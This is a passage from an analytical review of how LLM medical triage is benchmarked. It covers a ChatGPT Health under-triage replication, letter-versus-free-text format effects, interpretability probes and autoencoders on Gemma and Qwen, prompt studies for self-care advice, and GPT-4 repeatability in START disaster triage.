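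| DKA, with data | 12/12 | 6/6 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12/12 | 1/6 or 5/6 | 3/12 or 6/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, with data | 12/12 | 5/6 or 6/6 | 7/12 or 8/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4/12 | 1/6 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** | **20.8%** |

The same models have an emergency under-triage rate of 17% or 50%, depending on the format. The 50% is close to the original headline figure of 51.6%, but ChatGPT Health produced that figure while answering with letters, and most of its misses were on asthma. In the replication, the rate reaches 50% only in free text, and a heavy contributor is symptom-only DKA, a vignette that ChatGPT Health had triaged correctly in all 16 versions.

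The DKA vignette with laboratory results gets a safe triage answer in every format, and the symptom-only asthma vignette fails in every format. The rates differ between formats because of the other two vignettes.

Results can differ greatly between adjudicators. For symptom-only DKA with the original wording and free text, one adjudicator found that one of the six answers recommended the emergency department, while the other found that five of the same six did. Across all four vignettes in that format, the under-triage rate is 46% according to one adjudicator and 25% according to the other. The 35.4% in the table is the average of these two rates.

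### How same-day advice becomes a missed emergency

None of the free-text answers to the patient-style emergency messages told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks. All 48 labels below D were C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", and most of these answers were more urgent than that label implies. For symptom-only DKA, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like DKA and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. For symptom-only asthma, they advised being seen within hours at urgent care or an emergency department.

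Such an answer becomes an error in four steps:

1. The model recommends care today and names conditions for going to the emergency department.
2. The adjudicator, following its instructions, sets the conditions aside and scores the main recommendation, "today".
3. The scale has nothing between "24–48 hours" and "now", so "today" becomes C.
4. The gold label is D alone, so the benchmark records under-triage.

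The last step depends on the case. For suspected appendicitis, labelled C/D, the same advice would count as correct. The label matters because models often choose the lower level when both are acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health chose C over D in 72.7% of responses to the C/D cases. Choosing C is correct on those 24 vignettes, but it is an error on the four labelled D, where it produces the most alarming number in the study.

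Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched 720 free-text answers for key phrases and found that 60% gave conditional advice, making more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading or whether the chest tightness returned. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers did this. About 37% of all the answers asked the patient a direct question, and 9% asked for a measurement before deciding. These shares are rough because they come from keyword counts rather than human coding. The share of conditional answers was also 60% when the team kept the original wording and removed only the scaffold, so patient-style language did not cause it.

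Other triage tests have also had to score deferred decisions. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared chatbots with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's urgent health advice service. For a patient with a sudden form of glaucoma, the checker recommended a call with a nurse instead of immediate emergency care. The paper counted this as under-triage but noted that the call provides a safety net.

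A separate category for conditional answers would show how often models give them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, counted "no explicit recommendation" as its own outcome, which applied to only 1–4% of each model's answers. That category would miss most conditional plans, because "be seen today, and go to emergency if your breathing worsens" contains an explicit recommendation. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, added a "deferred" label for conditional answers from smaller open-weight models and found that deferral explained little of these models' format gap.

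### What the clinician's audit found

The team had a physician check a sample of the adjudicated answers, weighted towards difficult cases. The adjudicators had not obviously misread the answers. In the follow-up sample, the physician's reading of what the model had literally recommended always matched at least one adjudicator's.

The physician disagreed more often with the benchmark. The physician's own choice of triage level fell within the gold label's range in fewer than half of those cases. The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled responses as safe. Two of the sampled responses were to the symptom-only DKA and asthma vignettes, and the physician judged that both literally recommended C, that C was appropriate and that the advice was safe.

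This audit supports the case against the gold labels but weakens the idea that the scoring step created the under-triage. If the written responses recommended C, the adjudicators recorded them faithfully. Recommending C was then an error only if D is the only acceptable level, and one physician disagrees about that with the three who labelled the original vignettes. The sample is too small, and too heavily weighted towards hard cases, to show which view most clinicians would share.

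### Changed advice or changed scoring

The revised paper argues that the same advice is scored C when written as prose and D when given as a letter, so the under-triage rate is a property of the measurement. The data do not quite show this, because the prose and the letter came from separate responses. For symptom-only DKA with patient wording, the models chose D in 12 of 12 letter responses, while the adjudicators found an emergency recommendation in only 3 or 6 of the 12 prose responses.

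The model may make the same judgement each time, something like "today, and possibly now", and pick the more urgent option when it has to choose a letter. Or the format may change the recommendation itself. When it has space to write, the model may set out a plan with several branches and a milder first step. That difference would matter to the patient, since someone who reads "go to the ER now" will probably act differently from someone who reads "check your ketones and get seen today".

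Evaluators could separate these explanations by asking a model for prose and then, in the same conversation, asking it to choose the letter that best matches its answer. If the model chooses D for "get seen today", the scoring is the main problem. If it chooses C, the advice was less urgent in prose. A real change in the advice is at least plausible, because the physician read the two emergency answers as literally C.

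The significance tests are also less decisive than they look. To compare letter answers with free-text answers on patient wording, the team counted the answers whose correctness changed with the format. Of these, 68 were right only as a letter and 22 only as free text, which gives p = 0.000001. But that calculation treats each pair of answers as independent, although the same 60 cases recur across six models. A single vignette that is awkward to score in free text can produce a dozen changes.

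The four emergency vignettes, for example, yielded 38 correct letter responses out of 48 and an average of 24 correct prose responses. That difference of 14 accounts for about a third of the 5.7-point gap, though it comes from only four of the 60 vignettes. The effect is probably real, since four of the six models scored 4–13 points higher when they answered with a letter, but a test that accounted for many responses coming from the same vignette would give a much larger p-value.

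Only one physician checked the rewrites, which adds to the uncertainty. The rewrites they rejected included one of the four emergency vignettes, DKA with laboratory results. A second reviewer might have rejected others, and if a rewrite subtly changed how urgent a case was, the result would look like an effect of patient wording.

### What can be compared with ChatGPT Health

The difference between the replication's 16.7% and the original 51.6% does not show that the models are much safer than the ChatGPT Health test suggested. Both figures come from the same four vignettes and the same scaffold, but the comparison is unfair for two reasons.

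None of the replication's models was ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the team's region. The team used models through APIs, without whatever instructions and safety features OpenAI had built into the product, and the original study log lists an older and smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The replication's lower error rate may simply reflect better models.

The other reason is that the 51.6% pools all 16 versions of each vignette, while the replication used only the reference version. In that version, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one vignette of four. The fair comparison is therefore between 1 of 4 (25%) and 8 of 48 (17%), which is not good evidence of a difference.

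One miss in four is a very weak basis for comparison. If the four were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from under 1% to about 81%. ChatGPT Health also did unusually well on the reference version. Based on the counts in the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it missed about two in four on the average version.

The March paper contains a better comparison, although it covers only two models and two vignettes. The team ran the exact prompts for symptom-only asthma and symptom-only DKA in all 16 versions, giving 32 prompts that ChatGPT Health had also answered:

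| | Asthma under-triaged | DKA under-triaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 15/16 | 0/16 | 15/32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9/16 | 7/16 | 16/32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0/16 | 0/16 | 0/32 |

On these prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 missed as many emergencies as ChatGPT Health, while GPT-5.2 missed none. For DKA, Opus chose the emergency department 8 times out of 8 without an anchoring statement, but only once in 8 with one. The reference version omits the anchoring statement, the remark that reduced accuracy the most.

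The models sent DKA to the emergency department in every structured run of the two main experiments, but not in the additional check shown in this table, so the revised paper's claim that they did so in every structured run of both scenario sets is too broad. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rightly argue that an under-triage rate near 50% is not a stable property of frontier models, but such a rate can also occur with models other than ChatGPT Health and with formats other than free text.

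### Letting the model ask

A model that must answer with a letter cannot ask for missing information. In free text it can ask, but the test ends before the patient can reply, and the adjudicator scores its first message as the final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard this as the most important gap in their own study and in the wider literature. They propose a multi-turn test in which evaluators write the patient's replies in advance.

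For symptom-only DKA, a script might contain a glucose reading of 320 and a blood ketone level of 2.8, the values in the fuller version of the vignette. The patient would give either value if the model asked for it, and could answer "I don't know" to questions the script doesn't cover. The evaluator would then score the model's final recommendation. Every model would face the same patient, whereas a language model playing the patient might volunteer a crucial fact in one run and leave it out in the next.

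The existing data hint at what such a test would find. When the patient's message already included the DKA results, all 12 free-text answers recommended the emergency department. Many of the answers to the symptom-only version asked the patient to check glucose and ketones, so a second turn might well correct them. The paper also notes that a patient with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading available, so its absence from the original vignette is rather artificial.

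Asthma is less promising. Only 7 or 8 of the 12 free-text answers recommended the emergency department even when the message included oxygen and breathing measurements, so supplying those facts in a second turn might not be enough. A conversation could also create new problems, such as the model asking several minor questions while the patient gets worse. The model's first response would still need its own score, because some patients will read it and never reply.

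## Where the format effect arises inside open-weight models

Requiring a model to answer with a letter could change its triage answer in two ways. The instructions might change how the model processes the patient's case, or the model might process the case as usual and then convert the result into a different answer. The answers alone are not enough to tell which happened. Researchers can examine open-weight models more closely because anyone can download them and record the numbers they compute at each step.

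Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) did this with the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes. They posted the study in May as *Internal Representation, Not Clinical Knowledge* and revised it in October under a more cautious title, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They compare two hypotheses:

- Encoding shift: the answer scaffold changes the model's representation of the patient. Signals of medical content on the case text should then differ between formats, and the scaffold might make emergencies harder to tell from minor complaints.
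- Output mapping: the representation of the patient stays the same, and the format changes how the model turns it into an answer. The signals on the case text should then match, with differences appearing only near the point where the model answers.

### Free text helped one model and hurt another

The team tested the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Each model answered each prompt once, always producing the most probable next word, which largely removes run-to-run noise. Two other models judged the free-text answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both placed it within the gold label.

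| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient wording, letter | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Patient wording, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| **Change with free text** | **+16.7 points** | **−10.0 points** | **−6.7 points** |
| Original wording, letter | 58.3% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Original wording, free text | 63.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| **Change with free text** | **+5.0 points** | **−8.3 points** | **−5.0 points** |

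With patient wording, the change is statistically significant in both Gemma models (p = 0.031 for each) but not in Qwen (p = 0.45). With the original wording, each model's accuracy moved in the same direction as with patient wording, but none of the changes is significant. The frontier models in the replication also lost accuracy with free text on patient wording, so the smallest model is the exception.

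These gaps come from few vignettes. The 10-point loss in Gemma 3 12B comes from six, and in five of those the two answers differed by one triage level. Qwen's loss is a net four vignettes. The adjudicators disagreed on five of its free-text answers, and all five counted as wrong, so a more lenient scoring rule could have removed its gap.

Gemma 3 4B triaged 14 vignettes correctly in free text but incorrectly when it had to answer with a letter. In 13 of these, it chose B (see a doctor in the coming weeks) as its letter but recommended care within 24–48 hours in free text. It failed all four emergency vignettes (labelled D) in both formats.

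*ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven models on real patient cases with medical images, also found that neither format was consistently easier. Six scenarios appeared both as multiple choice and as free response, and the pass/fail result differed between formats in 16 of the 42 model-scenario pairs. Ten pairs passed only as free response and six only as multiple choice. But six of those ten came from a single neck-spine scenario, so a different set of scenarios could easily have favored multiple choice.

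### Features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers (2,560 in Gemma 3 4B) that the next layer uses. Many researchers think a single number often varies with several unrelated features of the text, which makes the raw vector hard to interpret.

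A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activation vector as a combination of a few features, each with its own direction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives a standard form of the first step, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where x is the activation vector, M and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list c is much longer than x but consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder uses it to rebuild x. The autoencoder for Gemma 3 4B has 16,384 features, with a median of 57 active on any one token. Researchers then infer what a feature responds to from the text that activates it.

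Fraile Navarro and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders and picked three medical features per layer. For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen, they compared the 60 patient messages with 30 everyday questions, such as how often to feed a new puppy, and kept features that responded to the medical messages but rarely to the others. The features for Gemma 3 4B came from earlier work on exam questions in three languages. In that work, disabling the features lowered the model's accuracy on medical questions but not on other subjects.

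A linear probe is a simpler method that multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict a label, such as whether the case is an emergency. ROC-AUC measures the probe's performance as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The case text under both formats

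The medical features were active on the case text with and without the answer scaffold. In 98–100% of case-feature pairs, the feature peaked within the patient's description. In the Gemma models, these peaks differed between formats by less than half a percent on average, compared with 12–28% for randomly chosen features of similar strength. For example, one feature in Gemma 3 4B peaked at 3,015 in both formats, on the word "neck" where a patient reports not using the neck muscles to breathe. Probes also identified emergencies from the case text, with a ROC-AUC of 0.95–1.00.

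This fits the output-mapping hypothesis, but the models' architecture largely guarantees the match between formats. In these models, the activations on a token depend only on that token and the text before it. The scaffold came after the case, so it could not affect the activations on the case text. The team acknowledges this and confirmed it by checking that random features also matched across formats when they looked only at tokens in the shared description.

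A fair test of encoding shift would put the instructions before the case. This order matters in practice because the ChatGPT Health template describes the patient after restricting the model to the information in the message. The team put the format instructions first in a side experiment on Gemma 3 4B, but they were testing whether a probe on the last token could predict which vignettes would change between right and wrong under another format. For changes from letter to free text, the ROC-AUC was 0.77–0.78 in the late layers, and it rose by 0.02–0.05 when the instructions came first. This result does not show whether the representation of the case changed.

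The medical features also indicate topic rather than urgency. The feature responds strongly to the patient who is not using the neck muscles, even though that is a reassuring sign. The emergency probes address urgency directly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the label, and that later layers may never use the information it finds. Sixty vignettes are also few for a classifier with thousands of inputs. They come in pairs from 30 scenarios, so a probe trained on one vignette of a pair could recognise the scenario in the other without detecting its urgency.

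### The last token before the letter

The model chooses its letter using the activations on the last token of the prompt. There, the three medical features were inactive in all 60 cases in every model. To see which features favoured each letter, the team calculated a direct contribution for each one:

contribution = feature's activation × (feature's direction · letter's output direction)

The dot is a dot product, which is large when the two directions align. The revised paper sorts the active features by where in the prompt they respond most strongly:

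| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of total direct contribution** | | |
| Three medical features | 0% | 0% |
| Features that peak on the scaffold | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| Features that peak on the case text | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| **Share of the chosen letter's lead over the runner-up** | | |
| Features that peak on the scaffold | 115.0% | 77.4% |
| Features that peak on the case text | −15.0% | 22.6% |

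(A share can exceed 100% when the other group favours the runner-up.)

The result depends on the definition of a scaffold feature. The May version counted only the 30 features most closely aligned with the difference between formats. By that definition, scaffold features made up 0.1% of the contribution in Gemma 3 4B and about half in Gemma 3 12B.

A feature that peaks on the scaffold can still carry information about the patient. Some probably do, because the scaffold is the same in every prompt, yet the models choose different letters for different cases and are mostly right. The lower half of the table is more relevant to the choice of letter, since a contribution that raises all four letters equally does not help to choose between them. In that half, features that peak on the case text supply more than a fifth of the lead in Gemma 3 12B.

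The inactive medical features cannot explain the format effect by themselves, because none of them is among the 20 most active features on the last token in either format. The emergency probes also do worse on that token in both formats. The two top-20 lists have almost nothing in common in the Gemma models and overlap by about a third in Qwen, but free text does not bring case-related features to the top either. In Gemma 3 12B, only 9% of the features unique to the free-text list peak on the patient's description.

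The May version also used a tool that turns an activation vector into a written description. For Gemma 3 12B, the descriptions at the end of the case text were mainly about medical content in all 60 cases. At the last token before the answer letter, they were always mainly about the quiz format, with medical content as a secondary subject. So some medical information probably remains there even though the three chosen features are inactive. The team did not run the tool on the last token of the free-text prompts, so the comparison between formats is incomplete.

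Work on simpler questions suggests why the last token looks this way. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B and a small Llama model as they answered multiple-choice questions. A probe could identify the winning option soon after the model had processed the list of options, but could identify its letter only later, close to the answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the early signal still followed the option's content and the late signal followed its new letter. The models seem to choose an option first and then attach a letter to it.

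If triage works as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model may have selected a recommendation before the last token, and the activations there would mostly represent the option's letter. The feature analysis by Fraile Navarro and colleagues covers the case text and the last token but not the end of the option list, where the model may make its choice. However, Wong and colleagues used school science questions and questions that required copying a colour from the prompt, which are much easier than triage.

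### Twenty-three other layouts

The study's clearest evidence comes from the models' answers. Gemma 3 4B's tendency to choose B could reflect a bias toward the letter or toward the recommendation listed under it. To distinguish between the two, the team reassigned the four recommendations to the four letters in all 23 other possible ways, which gave 1,380 prompts per model. A model biased toward a letter would keep choosing it as the recommendations moved, instead of changing letters to follow one recommendation.

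| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letter as in the standard layout | 22.4% | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| Same recommendation | 64.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, standard layout | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Average accuracy, 23 other layouts | 69.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |

The same-letter rates are better compared with 21.7% than with the 25% chance level the paper uses. Each recommendation keeps its original letter in 5 of the 23 layouts, so a model that always chose the same recommendation would repeat its original letter 21.7% of the time. All three models' rates are close to that, so they show little sign of a fixed preference for one letter.

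The layout still affected Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy was 15 points higher on average in the other layouts than in the standard one, and within 2 points of its free-text accuracy. Most of its apparent gain from free text therefore reflects its low accuracy in the standard layout, though the experiment does not explain why listing the options in order of urgency should lower accuracy. Option order can also change scores on medical exam questions. The other two models remained more accurate with letters than with free text even after the reshuffling, by 4.6 points for Gemma 3 12B and 7.1 for Qwen.

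Gemma 3 4B handled emergencies poorly in every layout. It chose the emergency department in 2 of its 1,380 responses, compared with 126 for Gemma 3 12B and 97 for Qwen.

### Correlation and cause

Features that are active when a model chooses a letter do not necessarily cause the choice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried to test this in Gemma 3 4B by changing the activations. They removed the three features most closely aligned with the format difference and, separately, subtracted the average difference between the two formats. At most two of the 60 letter answers changed. Both moved from C to B on vignettes where either was acceptable, so accuracy stayed the same. But the changes to the activations were small, about 0.4% of the vector's length on average in one test and at most 6.7% in the other, so the results are only weak evidence that the features do not affect the choice.

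Activation patching, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) used on multiple-choice questions, would be a stronger test. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one point from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. For triage, they could patch between two option layouts to find which parts of the model select a recommendation and which match it to an option letter.

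It is also uncertain how much the features capture. The autoencoders reconstruct the activation vectors with an error of about 14% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen, and the analysis misses whatever they lose. The calculation of direct contributions ignores later layers, which make up about a third of the network in Gemma 3 12B. There are only three medical features per layer, and the most widely active of them in Gemma 3 4B responded to only about three quarters of the cases.

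*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones on common tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model uses. The earlier disabling experiment makes the Gemma 3 4B features more credible, but the team that ran it selected the other two models' features using the same 60 vignettes that it then analysed.

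### Trying to correct missed hazards from the inside

If a model has the right information but fails to use it in its answer, changing its activations might correct the answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) on 400 patient messages, of which 144 contained a hazard that required action. The models answered in free text, so having to choose a letter could not have caused their errors. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with a ROC-AUC of 0.98.

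The team tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards, one on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts, and three on Qwen. The table shows the best result reported for each method in the main comparison:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
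| Shifting activations at a layer where hits and misses diverged | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at the layer where the probe did best | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected even more misses, 26 of 85, so the gain in the first row probably has little to do with medicine. The autoencoder result is hard to interpret because raising random features changed nothing either. The team trained that autoencoder on only these 400 messages, and about 1,455 features were active per token, which is hardly sparse. The last two methods helped on balance only at high strength, and they still left at least three quarters of the misses uncorrected. They also used a direction calculated from the test cases, which probably inflates their results.

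Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output. They subtract the share of hazards the model's answers detected from the probe's ROC-AUC, which is a different measure. When both are measured by accuracy, the gap is 26 points, with the probe right on 96% of messages and the model's answers right on 70%.

Even the probe's 96% may be weak evidence of the model's knowledge. A physician wrote half of the messages for the study, and 66% of those contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages in the other half. Classifying messages only by which half they came from would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the model's first layer, before most of the processing, which suggests that it relies heavily on vocabulary and style. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites research in which highly accurate probes similarly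 relied on differences in task format.

The model's 45% detection rate is partly a result of how its answers were scored. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator was sharing the patient's message, and the model often replied in the third person, with advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which the program counted as a miss. A refined program raised detection from 65 to 105 of the 144 hazards without any change to the model. That gain of 40 is more than twice the gain from the best method of changing Qwen's activations, although 39 hazards still went undetected.

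## Triage prompts compared directly: self-care advice and disaster triage

The ChatGPT Health replication varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. Two other studies varied the instructions, keeping the cases unchanged and always asking for one of a few fixed categories. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) compared a plain prompt with two modelled on human reasoning. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 nine prompts for the same task and measured how much its answers varied.

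### Three prompts for 45 patients

Kopka and Feufel reused the 45 patient posts from the RepVig study. Two physicians had labelled 2 of them as emergencies, 30 as non-emergencies and 13 as suitable for self-care. Emergencies are rare in the set because its mix of symptoms matches what people usually bring to online advice tools.

All ten models came from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3, o4 mini, o4 mini high, and two versions each of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, one with reasoning off ("Instant") and one with it on ("Thinking"). Each model answered every case ten times under each prompt, which gave 13,500 responses.

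All three prompts define the levels in the same words. Emergency means calling 911 or going straight to the emergency room, non-emergency means seeing a doctor, for example in the next week, and self-care means letting the problem improve and reviewing it in a few days. The prompts differ in what comes next:

- **Default:** only the answer format, which is one of the three levels.
- **Recognition-primed:** an instruction to decide as experienced people often do in familiar situations. The model should ask whether the case matches typical cases it knows, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out, and change it if it would not work. It writes an analysis and then the answer.
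- **Data-frame:** an instruction to form a "frame", or working idea of what is going on, and test it against the details. The prompt lists seven operations, such as questioning the frame and comparing it with alternatives. The model writes a reflection and then the answer.

The two longer prompts therefore also let the model write before it answers. A fourth prompt that only asked for step-by-step thinking would have separated the effect of writing first from the effect of the two theories, but the study did not include one.

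### Where the gain came from

| Gold label | Cases | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Non-emergency | 30 | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care | 13 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| **All cases** | **45** | **63.3%** | **67.6%** | **66.7%** |

From the bottom row alone, a reader might think that the new prompts made the models slightly better at triage in general. In fact nearly all of the improvement is in self-care. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, so each level contributes its own change multiplied by its share of the cases. For the recognition-primed prompt:

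- Self-care: 13/45 × 16.4 = +4.7 points
- Non-emergency: 30/45 × −0.5 = −0.3 points
- Emergency: 2/45 × −2 = −0.1 points

These add up to the overall gain of 4.3 points. With the same prompts and models, the gain would have been zero on a benchmark without self-care cases and 16 points on one with only self-care cases.

The emergency row provides very little evidence about safety, because accuracy was already 100% with the default prompt and the new prompts could only match it or do worse. The 98% and 99% correspond to four and two misses in 200 responses. The paper's text may have swapped these figures, because its results for individual models show two misses with the recognition-primed prompt and four with the data-frame prompt, all four by GPT-4.1.

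Kopka and Feufel give a confidence interval of 98.2–100% for the default prompt, but this treats 200 responses to two patients as if they were responses to 200 patients. Two successes in two cases are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing safety conclusions from these cases.

The non-emergency row is flat because changes in opposite directions offset each other. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on these cases rose from 68.0% to 87.0% with the data-frame prompt. This gave it the largest overall gain of any model, 13 points, although it got no self-care cases right under either prompt. Its errors under the default prompt were therefore almost certainly recommendations to go to the emergency room unnecessarily.

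GPT-4.1 changed in the other direction. With the recognition-primed prompt, its accuracy rose from 0% to 43.8% on self-care cases but fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on non-emergencies. The additional errors on non-emergencies could be under-triage ("self-care") or over-triage ("emergency"). Accuracy by level shows which cases a prompt affects, but judging the change also requires knowing the direction of the errors. Over-triage made up 88% of all errors in the study, but that figure pools the three prompts.

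### The gain depended on the model

| Self-care accuracy | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 16.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| o3 | 13.1% | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| o4 mini | 46.9% | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| o4 mini high | 48.5% | 59.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 5.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 16.9% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
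| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, almost never recommended self-care under any prompt. Kopka and Feufel suggest that it leans towards professional care and that prompting does not change this. The November 2025 version of their paper, *Increasing LLM Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, covered only the six older models and reported overall gains of 5.5 points with the recognition-primed prompt and 5.4 with the data-frame prompt. Adding four GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models reduced these gains to 4.3 and 3.4. For those four models alone, the average gains were 2.7 and 0.3. The effect of the clinician-style instruction in the ChatGPT Health replication also varied widely across models.

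It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the theories of decision-making. Kopka and Feufel argue that extra reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because models with built-in reasoning improved too. In their regression, those models also improved more. In percentage points, however, the recognition-primed prompt raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 for models without built-in reasoning and 2.7 for models with it, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from writing an analysis first.

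The regression gives odds ratios of 2.26 and 2.05 for the two prompts, although accuracy rose by only about 4 percentage points. These odds ratios compare answers from the same model to the same case. Many cases were nearly always answered correctly or nearly always answered incorrectly whatever the prompt, so the pooled percentages give an odds ratio of only about 1.2.

Kopka and Feufel ran two checks. They merged emergency and non-emergency into one category, leaving only professional care and self-care, and the overall pattern stayed similar. They also reran the models with the largest and smallest gains, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 Instant, at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output much less random. The results were again similar, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gain. Neither check varied the wording of the new prompts, and another description of recognition-primed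 reasoning might have worked better or worse.

### Nine prompts for one disaster protocol

Franc and colleagues ran their study on GPT-4 in September 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, but its design is still useful.

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a flowchart for sorting casualties at the scene of a disaster. Red patients need immediate care, yellow patients can wait, green patients can walk, and black patients are not expected to survive. Five disaster-medicine physicians independently wrote nine prompts. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, and Diagnostic Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT)*, the team's poster, prints one of them. That prompt gives the model the role of a trained paramedic, forbids triage methods other than START, and lists the signs to check, such as walking, breathing rate, pulse and ability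 to obey commands.

The team borrowed its method from industry, where engineers use a gage repeatability and reproducibility study to check a measuring instrument, or gage. Several workers each measure the same parts several times with it. Variation among one worker's readings of the same part indicates poor repeatability, and variation between different workers' readings of that part indicates poor reproducibility. The rest of the variation comes from real differences between the parts, which the instrument is supposed to detect.

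In the START study, GPT-4 was the instrument, 391 simulated patients were the parts, and the nine prompts took the place of the workers. The procedure had four steps:

1. Send every patient to GPT-4 with every prompt, ten times each, for 35,190 responses.
2. Turn the colours into numbers from 1 (red) to 4 (black).
3. Measure how far the ten answers to the same patient and prompt spread, which gives repeatability.
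4. Measure how far the answers to the same patient differ between prompts, which gives reproducibility.

An earlier study by the same group applied this design to emergency-department triage, using GPT-3.5 and the five-level Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale:

| | START, GPT-4 | Canadian scale, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts × patients × repeats | 9 × 391 × 10 | 6 × 61 × 30 |
| Variation due to patients | 81% | about 75% |
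| Variation due to repeats | 14% | 21.0% |
| Variation due to prompts | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 47.5% |
| Under-triage | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| Over-triage | 32.9% | 38.7% |

In both studies, sending the same prompt again produced more variation than switching to another physician's prompt. In the START study, GPT-4 triaged each combination of patient and prompt ten times, and it gave the same colour every time for only about half of them. For 99 of the 3,519 combinations, the ten answers included both red and black. Only 27 of the 391 patients received the same colour in all 90 responses.

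As in the self-care study, the overall rate does not show how accuracy differed by triage level. Of GPT-4's responses for red patients, 19.1% were under-triaged, but only 35 of the 391 patients were red, so the overall under-triage rate was 3.1%. This breakdown pools the nine prompts, so it cannot show which patients a particular prompt helped.

### A small share of variation and a large gap in accuracy

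Although the prompts account for only about 4% of the variation, the template range was 25 points:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average spread over ten repeats, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 71.8% | 0.46 |
| 9 | 71.3% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68.7% | 0.66 |
| 7 | 66.8% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 63.1% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 60.6% | 0.53 |
| 8 | 54.4% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 46.7% | 1.27 |

The two results are compatible. Suppose two prompts lead to the same colour for three patients in four and to colours one level apart for the fourth. Their accuracy could differ by 25 percentage points, while their average ratings would differ by at most a quarter of a level. That is small compared with the difference between a patient who can walk and one who is dying, and differences between patients make up most of the total variation in ratings. A more varied set of patients could reduce the prompts' share of that variation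 further without changing how the model responds to any one patient.

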